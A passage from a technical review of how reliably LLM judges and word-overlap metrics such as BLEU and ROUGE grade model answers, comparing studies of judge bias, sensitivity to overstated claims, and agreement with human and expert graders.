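One remedy is to collect several verdicts and take a majority vote, which works well if the errors are independent. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent votes would be right 78% of the time. In practice, a judge tends to make the same mistakes each time. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between repeated errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges on LLMBar, and at 0.94 or more for Qwen3. By their formula, with a correlation of 0.7, the majority of three votes would be right only 70.4% of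 the time.

On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy of repeated votes by a median of 0.078, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed it by 0.008. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. A benchmark that uses voting should therefore report how closely the errors are correlated as well as the number of votes.

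### Stability and sensitivity

A sound judge has to change its verdict when an edit changes the substance of an answer, and keep it when the edit doesn't. For example, the grade should stay the same if someone rewrites the breakfast answer in a more formal style, but change if they replace "raise attendance" with "lower attendance".

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these conditions into two rates, which they call invariance and construct sensitivity:

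stability = share of substance-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of substance-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Most tests of judge bias measure only stability. Researchers swap the order of two answers, add padding or change the formatting, and count how often the verdict changes. A judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass these tests with a stability of 1 but have a sensitivity of 0, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have the opposite scores.

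The verdicts of these two judges give no information about the answers, and the average of the two rates is 0.5 for both judges. Chen and colleagues therefore report the rates separately. They also compare judges at similar levels of stability, because a judge can become more sensitive just by changing its verdict more readily.

### How seven judges graded overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges detect when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish two ways of overstating a claim. Suppose the evidence supports "School breakfasts may raise attendance in poor districts." Changing "poor districts" to "all districts" widens the claim. Deleting "may" strengthens it by stating a possible effect as fact.

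One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had not changed. Three people then judged whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which was the edit. The human step mattered because, in an earlier version, an edit passed only if the checking model classified it as broadening the claim, and the model rejected all 12 strengthening edits. Each of its responses described the change but labeled it unimportant.

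The annotators agreed on 85% of the items. The researchers kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not. They then had seven judges from other model families grade the sentences and set each judge's cutoff so that its stability was at least 0.90.

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Widens the claim | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring field | Widens the claim | 44.5% |
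| Single observation restated as a general fact | Widens the claim | 35.8% |
| Larger population | Widens the claim | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strengthens the claim | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strengthens the claim | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Strengthens the claim | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Surface only | 8.4% |
| More formal style | Surface only | 5.3% |
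| Different formatting | Surface only | 2.9% |

Average stability was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges did respond to substance, changing their verdicts almost six times as often after a real change as after a surface edit, but they still missed about two thirds of the real changes. The share detected ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The judges detected widened claims more often than strengthened ones, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. The gap of 0.121 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.19. All seven judges showed a gap in this direction, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The gap does not hold for every kind of edit, since judges detected a removed condition, which is a form of strengthening, more often than two of the four kinds of widening. Edit length does not seem to explain the gap, because the typical change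 in length was about 5% for both types and the judges' slight preference for longer sentences would have made the gap smaller.

The stability figure is probably too high. The researchers had planned two more surface edits, both of which lengthened the sentence, but dropped them because the annotators could not agree on whether the meaning had changed. The figure therefore covers formatting, style and clause order, but not padding.

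The sensitivity figure could be an underestimate for some uses. A judge may detect a change but give the same grade because its scale is too coarse. The seven judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better. The test covered four domains, but the results aren't broken down by domain.

A numerical scale can look more precise than the judge's grades are. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade on the same item only 41% of the time at temperature zero. GLM-4.7-flash repeated its grade 98% of the time, but its grades offered only two usable cutoffs.

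These results concern single scientific sentences that overstate their evidence. Summaries of evidence often depend on hedges and conditions, so it seems reasonable to infer that judges would also miss a dropped hedge in a page-long research summary, or a missing condition in an answer about company revenue. However, a reference answer containing the hedge might make its absence easier to notice.

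There is some evidence of low sensitivity on other tasks. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, ran a competition in which systems answered questions from a supplied text and judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. One trap question asked how bacteria produce human insulin, although the text was about a Czech political party's election committee. One system explained the process from general knowledge, and Gemma 3 27B gave its answer 95. The same judge gave 100 to an answer that called a true statement false. These errors are much larger than a missing "may", though the examples don't show how often judges miss them.

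As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose testing judges with both kinds of edit and having people confirm which edits change the substance. This measures the fault but doesn't repair it. They predict that majority voting will make judges more stable without making them more sensitive, but they have not tested this. Their abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but they have not run that experiment either.

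### Why public label sets can flatter a judge

Researchers often validate a judge on a public set of answer pairs in which human raters or the set's designers marked the better answer. High agreement with these labels is weaker evidence for the judge if simple features of the text also predict them, because a judge that favors shorter or tidier answers could then match many of the labels for the wrong reason.

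Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation, digits and short runs of characters. On four public sets of answer pairs, the classifiers picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Those voters may still have been judging content, since a longer answer may contain more useful information and runs of characters carry some meaning.

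RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers, shows how hard it is to control for length. It was designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that a judge could not do well just by favoring longer answers. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Surface features cannot explain all the agreement between judges and labels. On RewardBench, the surface classifiers reached 62.4%, while the weakest of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges reached 83% and the best 96%. Still, 83% is less impressive compared with the classifiers' 62.4% than with the 50% expected from guessing, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the classifier's result beside the judge's. Better benchmark design can also reduce the problem. RM-Bench deliberately includes three levels of style for every pair, and the classifiers reached only 54.7%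 on it.

### Length, order, format and self-preference

The best-known complaint about model judges is that they prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with much larger effects in studies from around 2023. Their result comes from one pairwise prompt, with the judges' step-by-step reasoning turned off or limited, so it may not hold for other rubrics.

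Yang and colleagues found length bias with a different test, in which they added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers in LLMBar. Their measure of the bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, which is still not negligible. The two results are compatible, because a correlation over many natural answers can be near zero even if padding changes some individual verdicts. The three judges in *RECOM* also gave higher relevance ratings to models with longer answers. A padding test on the benchmark's own answers is easy to run and would show whether its judge has this bias.

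Order effects vary much more between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second positions, and how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Departure from an even split, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
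| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Norman and colleagues report that in earlier studies, swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. The best recent judges are far below that range, but some cheaper ones are still in it on the harder questions of JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 shows why both measures are useful. Swapping changed 18% of its verdicts, but changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out, so it barely favored either position overall. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since its verdicts were among the least repeatable.

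The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zongjie Li and colleagues in which correcting for order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. If the two verdicts disagree, a benchmark can count the pair as a tie, which removes the advantage of position but doesn't show which answer was better.

Formatting changed only 2.9% of verdicts in Chen and colleagues' test. But that figure comes from 20 edits to single sentences, so it is weak evidence about the effect of headings and bullet points in a long report. None of these studies tested the obvious remedy of converting all answers to plain text before grading.

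Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, or those of related models. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that reports it, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured it, so their audits don't show whether it has shrunk in recent judges. The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't being compared. Shevtsova and colleagues ruled out GPT judges because they were testing GPT models, but they did not test whether a GPT judge would have been biased.

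### Two judges that erred in opposite directions

A judge can avoid one possible bias and still be inaccurate. Shevtsova and colleagues graded the Russian answers with POLLUX and the English ones with DeepSeek-R1, using the same four labels. A linguist then classified the cases where each judge disagreed with human annotators.

| Effect of the error on the final score | POLLUX, Russian | DeepSeek-R1, English |
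|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer marked incorrect | 37 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answer marked correct | 21 | 36 |
| None, because both labels count the same | 19 | 49 |
| All errors | 77 | 96 |

The error rates are similar, at 5.0% and 6.2% of the 1,543 questions. But among the errors that affected the final score, 64% of POLLUX's were too strict and 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too lenient. POLLUX's most common errors were calling correct answers incomplete and treating wrong answers as correct ones with extra detail. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 21 plainly wrong answers as fully correct. Both judges erred most often because they failed to identify the main point of an answer.

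If these counts cover one answer per question, the errors would lower a Russian score by about 1 point and raise an English score by about 1.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.6 in Russian and 82.0 in English, so these errors alone could account for most of the difference. Shevtsova and colleagues warn that differences between the languages may partly reflect the judges. Each judge graded only one language, so the language may also have affected the judging. Having one judge grade the same answers in both languages would help separate these explanations, but Shevtsova and colleagues found no judge with comparable evidence of agreement with humans in Russian and English.

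Checking a model judge against other model judges is a weaker test than checking it against people. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of questions about images, four GPT and Gemini judges graded the same 250 answers and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867. The sample had equal numbers of answers from each fifth of the scale, which tends to produce higher agreement than a sample of mostly similar quality. When the judges disagreed, the main causes were superficial keyword matching and excessive leniency. If all four had been lenient about the same answers, their agreement would have been even higher.

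## Studies that compare both scores with human grades

Tests with edited or shuffled answers can reveal a fault in a score, but not how often the fault matters on ordinary answers. To find out, researchers collect answers from several systems, have people grade a sample, and calculate how closely each automatic score follows the human grades.

How well each score agrees with human grades depends a lot on the study's design. When people mark answers only as right or wrong, some researchers convert the overlap score to pass or fail too, for example by passing every answer with a token F1 of at least 0.5. A badly chosen cutoff can then make the score look worse than it is. It also matters whether the graders see the reference answer, because graders who use it as their standard will tend to reward some of the same resemblance to it that overlap scores measure.

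### InstructGPT on factual questions

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave 301 factual questions to 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia before answering. The other two were InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answering from memory with either 64 worked examples in its prompt or none. Two of the researchers used a search engine to mark each answer right or wrong, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was the reference answer. A third person settled their disagreements.

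| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR², searches Wikipedia | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR, searches Wikipedia | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, and its F1 was 35 points lower than EMDR²'s. The gap in the human grades was less than 2 points. Across all 12 systems, Kendall's tau between F1 and the human grades was 0.37, so the two ordered roughly 45 of the 66 pairs of systems the same way. With a model judge in place of F1, tau was 0.75, or roughly 58 pairs.

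The judge was InstructGPT, which was given the question, the reference and the candidate answer and classified the candidate as correct or incorrect. It ranked InstructGPT without examples first, 9 points above the version with examples, which people had ranked highest. People had rejected 86 answers from the version without examples, and 47 of these contained statements that the researchers could not trace to any evidence. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4, given the same task, accepted only 9. A judge's ranking can therefore match the human ranking fairly well even when the judge accepts most of the long, fluent, unsupported answers.

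InstructGPT was also grading its own answers, which may have raised their scores. Later studies differ on how common this is. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each rated its own answers higher than the other two judges did, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no such preference on reading-comprehension questions, where grading depends less on taste.

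### Newer studies of short answers

Ho and colleagues had eight models answer 161 questions about supplied texts, and two of the researchers graded the 1,288 answers. The correlation with the human grades was 0.17 for exact match, 0.36 for token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. With this cutoff, F1 marks even "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" wrong when the reference is "EPA".

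Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected 3,000 wordier answers from five models and had people mark whether each matched the reference. Token F1 verdicts agreed with the human ones on 29% of the answers, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. F1's agreement was this low mainly because it marked nearly every answer wrong, while people accepted most of them. A lower cutoff would presumably have helped, though the paper doesn't report how much. Another model judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did no better than chance, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.004 with the human ones.

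*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, testing 36 open models on 15 tasks. The tasks are multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and questions whose answers come from a supplied passage, so none requires synthesis. Each model had to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which a script extracted. The passage questions are the most relevant to token F1 because the script scored them with ROUGE-L, which also measures word overlap.

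On the four sets of passage questions, the script gave the right verdict on 67% to 77% of answers. As a judge, Gemma 3 12B was right on 81% to 93%, while JudgeLM 33B, a model trained specifically for grading, was right on only 32% to 54%. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 210 million parameters, to compare answers with references, and it was right on 88% to 91%. Benchmark developers who cannot run a large judge therefore have an alternative to word overlap.

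ROUGE-L also changed the rankings on passage questions. It lowered measured accuracy by 12 to 31 points for the 13 models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report in detail. Because the losses were uneven, Qwen3 8B fell about 7 places among the 36 models and Llama 3 70B rose more than 6. Even models that followed the required format lost points, often because they wrote too much after "Final answer:".

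This study treated the verdicts of another model, Nemotron Super, as correct, though Nemotron might share some mistakes with the judges. People checked a random sample with 3,212 annotations and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time. Gemma's lead over ROUGE-L was 9 to 23 points, so errors in Nemotron's verdicts are unlikely to explain it unless they are concentrated in the passage questions.

The gap between the two methods can be much smaller when answers consist mostly of names. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for lists, compared a judge and a simple ROUGE-1 cutoff with human verdicts on 3,313 list items. Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.79 for the judge and 0.74 for the cutoff.

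*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian places, people and history. Typical answers are 20 to 30 characters long. Two native speakers graded each response from several models, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it.

| Score | Ranking of systems (Spearman) | Single answers (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
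| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

ChrF counts shared runs of characters instead of whole words, which suits languages whose nouns change their endings. The overlap scores ranked the systems nearly as well as the judge did, but they were much worse on single answers. The rankings covered only about five systems in each language, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of five lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.9. The difference between 0.87 and 0.95 is therefore less than one such swap per ranking.

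The judge accepted about 8% of the answers that people rejected. The rate was roughly 12% when the questions and answers were in English and 3% to 5% when they were in the local language. This difference, which the overall correlation of 0.79 does not show, would slightly favor English in any comparison between languages.

### Longer answers

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* covers answers that are closer to synthesis. People graded 2,079 paragraph-length answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness, with the reference answer beside each one. The questions came from ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers), WikiEval (factual questions about recently edited Wikipedia pages) and ASQA (ambiguous factual questions with several correct readings).

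The table gives Spearman correlations with the human grades for ROUGE-L and for GPT-4o as a judge, with either a simple prompt or one with detailed criteria. The "within models" rows average the study's seven correlations, each calculated on one model's answers. The "overall" rows show the figures that the study calls averages, which are probably correlations over all the answers together. They cannot be averages of the seven, because on ANTIQUE both judge figures are higher than any single model's.

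| Questions | ROUGE-L | Judge, simple prompt | Judge, detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE, within models | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ANTIQUE, overall | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval, within models | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| WikiEval, overall | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On open-ended questions, ROUGE-L scores had almost no relation to the human grades, while the judge's scores followed them well. On factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L did slightly better than the judge. Answers in both sets were long, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Any good reply to a question about a Wikipedia page must contain certain names and facts, whereas two good replies to a request for advice may share few words.

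The results on ASQA also suggest that matching specific facts can work for grading long answers. ROUGE-L had an overall correlation of only 0.11, but checking whether the expected short answers appeared anywhere in the text reached 0.41. That was about the same as GPT-4o with a simple prompt (0.42) and better than Claude 3.5 (0.33) or Gemini 2.0 (0.32). GPT-4o with detailed criteria did best, at 0.55.

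Judges do worse on much longer documents. To benchmark judges on long-form output, Chen and colleagues collected expert judgments on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The outputs averaged about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of judge model and prompt, average accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for guessing between two answers. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67.

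Two errors by the judge, Qwen3-Max, show how it can overrate a research report. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but dealt with the uncertain orientation in only a few sentences. The judge gave it 9.26 and the human grader 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a data-transfer method Anthropic had recently released, but the report mostly described a different kind of streaming. The judge confused the two and gave the report 8.85, against a human score of 5.37.

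Accuracy fell as documents got longer on some tasks, but not on creative writing or medical reviews. Chen and colleagues counted refusals to grade and prompts too long for the model as errors, so some of the low accuracy reflects practical failures. Their results show that judges are unreliable on such documents, but the study did not test whether overlap scores are more reliable.

### German law exams, where overlap scores did well

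The best evidence in favor of overlap scores on long answers comes from *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people and models wrote solutions, often more than a thousand words long, to German law exam cases. For 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by an unaided person, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who had written it.

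| Score | Correlation with the average human grade, all 45 solutions | 15 solutions written by models |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 | 0.64 |

METEOR is an overlap score that gives more weight to recall than to precision. On the full set, all three overlap scores agreed with the human grades nearly as well as the judge did. They agreed slightly better than the judge on solutions written by models, which matter most for a benchmark of models. Errors in the human grades are unlikely to explain this result, since several blind reviewers graded each solution. Answer brevity is also an unlikely explanation, since the solutions were not very short.

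The reviewers often disagreed, but their averaged grades had a reliability of 0.84. A perfect scorer should therefore reach a correlation of about 0.92 with those grades, so both methods left some real differences in quality unexplained.

Fixed terminology is probably part of the explanation. A German exam solution states the rule to be examined, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion, in that order. A good solution also has to cite the right sections of the right statutes. Nagl and colleagues think this is why good solutions share many word sequences with the reference. A student who identifies the correct legal problem will use much of the reference's vocabulary, while one who misses it will cite other provisions.

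The reviewers also graded with a rubric that refers to the reference solution. This is a legitimate way to mark an exam, but it gives overlap scores an advantage they lacked in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, whose graders never saw the references. A solution that reaches a defensible result by a different method might lose marks from the reviewers as well as on BLEU.

The three models that wrote the shortest solutions, averaging 691 to 825 words, had the lowest average BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores and the lowest judge grades. Holding length constant weakened the correlation between overlap and the human grades but did not remove it. Among models that write longer solutions, the one with higher overlap can still receive a lower grade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,355 words and a METEOR score of 0.270, compared with 1,422 words and 0.203 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the judge graded Opus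 about 10 points higher out of 100.

The samples are also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.70 on 45 solutions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.82, and the judge's 0.76 has one of roughly 0.60 to 0.86. On 15 solutions, the interval for the judge's 0.64 is about 0.2 to 0.9. The apparent lead of overlap scores on solutions written by models may therefore be due to chance. Nagl and colleagues treat these figures as showing a direction, not a precise size.

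They also tested whether their judge favored text that resembled the reference. With that bias, the judge's grades should have been higher relative to the reviewers' grades for solutions with high overlap. They were lower, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.54 between overlap and the judge's grade minus the human one. This is evidence against the bias, but it isn't conclusive, because a judge that uses a narrower range of grades than people do will grade good solutions too low, and in this sample the good solutions were also the ones with high overlap.

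The result doesn't extend to every kind of legal answer. On nearly 7,000 model solutions to published exam cases, the three overlap scores correlated with the judge's scores at 0.42 to 0.52. On short yes-or-no questions that require a brief reason, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.28. These figures compare overlap with a judge, not with people, but the drop makes sense because two short answers can cite the same section and use the same terms while reaching opposite conclusions.

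### BLEU and chatbot preferences

A second favorable result comes from general chatbot conversations, so specialized vocabulary cannot explain it. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, where users had chosen between two answers to each prompt. They had other models write reference answers and predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, this prediction was right 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, were right about 75% to 78% of the time.

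Always picking the longer answer was right 65.1% of the time, and BLEU beat that by about 9 points. BLEU's accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the references. It was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a model with half a billion parameters, which is worse than picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. In this setup, a strong model writes a good answer and BLEU measures how close the other answers come to it, so much of the accuracy comes from the strong model.

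Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for training models. This is a severe test, because training reinforces any easy way to raise the score. The trained models did about as well as ones trained with a reward model, in both automatic tests and human evaluations. BLEU was much less useful for mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. The results show which answers people prefer in ordinary chats, and a preferred answer is not necessarily a correct synthesis.

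### What a correlation with human grades cannot show

A high correlation can come entirely from one very bad system. Suppose people give four systems average grades of 60, 61, 62 and 63, and the same systems' automatic scores are 63, 62, 61 and 60. The order is reversed, and Pearson's correlation is −1. If a fifth system gets 20 on both measures, Pearson's correlation jumps to 0.99, although the automatic score still ranks the other four in reverse order. Spearman's rho rises only from −1 to 0.

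*Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports that treating the uncorrected text as another system's output raised the correlations of most scores so much that the scores became difficult to compare. The ANTIQUE results may show a milder version of this effect. The judge's correlation averaged 0.61 within each model's answers but was 0.83 across all answers pooled together, and at least some of the increase probably comes from differences in quality between the seven models.

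The evidence for overlap scores is much weaker when systems are similar in quality. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgments is near 0 when the systems being ranked have similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly concludes that the gains in automatic scores commonly reported in papers may not reliably predict how human graders would judge the systems.

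A more useful test than correlation is to count how often a score ranks two systems in the same order as human graders do, and to report close pairs separately. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) describes this kind of pairwise test as easier to interpret than correlation and less sensitive to outliers. The test doesn't remove the noise in the human grades, which can itself reverse the order of two similar systems. Comparisons with human grades also go out of date, because a score that separated the weak systems of a few years ago may not separate today's.

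System-level correlations are also a poor guide to how well a metric scores single answers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a study from another field, where phrasing is prescribed, compared ROUGE-L with a judge's ratings. The correlation was 0.51 across 4,500 single outputs and 0.90 across the models' average scores. The lower figure is the relevant one for a researcher who uses ROUGE-L to discard bad answers from a dataset.

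A correlation doesn't change if one grader is consistently stricter than another. On ASQA, most of GPT-4o's scores were around 3, while most human scores were around 5. A judge that subtracted 2 from every human grade would correlate perfectly with the human grades, but if a benchmark required a score of at least 4 to pass, the judge would fail many answers that people had passed.

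## How far expert graders agree on long answers

Researchers usually check both scoring methods against human grades, so the reliability of those grades matters. If experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, a judge that contradicts one of them is not necessarily wrong. Experts may disagree because one overlooks a mistake, because they care about different qualities, or because an answer has more than one defensible grade.

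### Experts in seven fields

Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 freelancers with degrees in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). The experts read pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes. Some pairs had two human answers, and others had one human answer and one by GPT-3. The study collected 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

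Agreement could be measured in only the four fields that had more than one expert, not in the other three. Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two graders, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Each field had only 20 pairs, so the differences between fields mean little. Overall, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

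One physics question was how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One expert rejected an answer that compared sound to colliding ocean waves because the two are different kinds of wave. The other chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to picture. Both seem to have understood the answer, but they disagreed about whether its clarity made up for the flaw.

Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 written by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers gave more weight to conciseness and specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

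The real difference between the groups may be smaller, because they judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much. The experts also had instructions to look for factual errors and for parts of the question that an answer had missed, which would have encouraged them to mention both.

### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied longer answers in the form of reports by six AI systems on computer science research questions. The questions came from the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark, whose judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them. Answer recall is the share of rubric points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations, and citation precision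 is the share of citations that support their claims.

In the main test, two experts ranked the three reports for each question, with ties allowed. They gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the 600 pairs of reports. Random verdicts would match about a third of the time if wins, losses and ties were equally common.

In many of the disagreements, one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these cases get half credit. But the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could raise agreement by at most 22.5 points, to 77.5%. The researchers may have given full credit instead, in which case the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

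Agreement also depended on how different the systems were. The experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when comparing the best system with the worst, but on 55.3% when comparing the best two. When two systems are close in quality, graders can differ from each other by more than the systems do. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of AI-assisted cancer research, two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of system differed by 0.39.

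Experts can agree much more closely on long documents. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares machine-written literature reviews, pairs of experts agreed about 86% of the time on which review was more useful overall.

Hwang and colleagues then tested whether it matters how well a grader knows the topic. In the near-expert setting, four experts each graded reports on five benchmark questions in or near their own field. In the deep-expert setting, the same four and a fifth expert each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately and graded the reports on those questions. Since the graders were mostly the same people, "near" and "deep" describe how well the questions fit their expertise.

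The judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs, but with deep experts' preferences on only 57.3% of 75 pairs. Kendall's tau fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate what a general researcher would think of a report, but cannot apply the more specific expectations of someone who knows the topic well. Consistent with this explanation, the judge's agreement with experts' ratings of citation recall fell from 63.3% for near-experts to 53.3% for deep experts, perhaps because deep experts have firmer views about how much support a claim needs.

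In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 disagreements with the judge about whether a passage was relevant, and saw the judge's reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdict about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time. When they didn't keep it, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's verdict, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. This suggests near-experts were less sure of their grades. It doesn't explain the drop from 65.0% to 57.3%, though, because the experts had not seen the judge's reasons when they first graded. Deep experts also agreed with the judge on relevance more often than near-experts did.

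The drop may also be due to chance. Even if every pair is treated as independent, the difference of 7.7 points has a 95% interval of about −9 to 24. The true interval is probably wider, because each set of three reports supplies three overlapping pairs. The two settings also used different questions, and a system called Falcon replaced one called Elicit in the deep-expert setting. The change of system probably didn't cause the drop, because experts had regularly disagreed with the judge about Elicit's reports. Only one expert graded each deep-expert question, so it is unclear how well two deep experts would have agreed.

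### Rating one quality at a time

In both settings, the experts rated each quality separately before ranking the reports. The table shows how often the judge's score for each quality matched the experts' overall preference, and how often it matched their rating of that quality.

| Judge's score | Near-experts, overall preference | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same quality |
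|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

An expert's overall preference combines several qualities, so a report that covers every expected point can still lose because its citations are weak or its prose is hard to follow. The judge's recall score would then contradict the expert's preference even if both were right. The experts also weighted the qualities differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another expert gave much more weight to citation recall.

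Separate ratings improved agreement most on answer recall and made little difference on citation precision. Raw agreement also depends on the number of ties, so it may exaggerate the improvement. For deep experts, Kendall's tau on answer recall rose only from 0.09 to 0.21.

Some of the disagreement about citations arose because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. Hwang and colleagues therefore had 15 researchers check 80 claims that the judge had also checked. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

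### Interpretations of interviews

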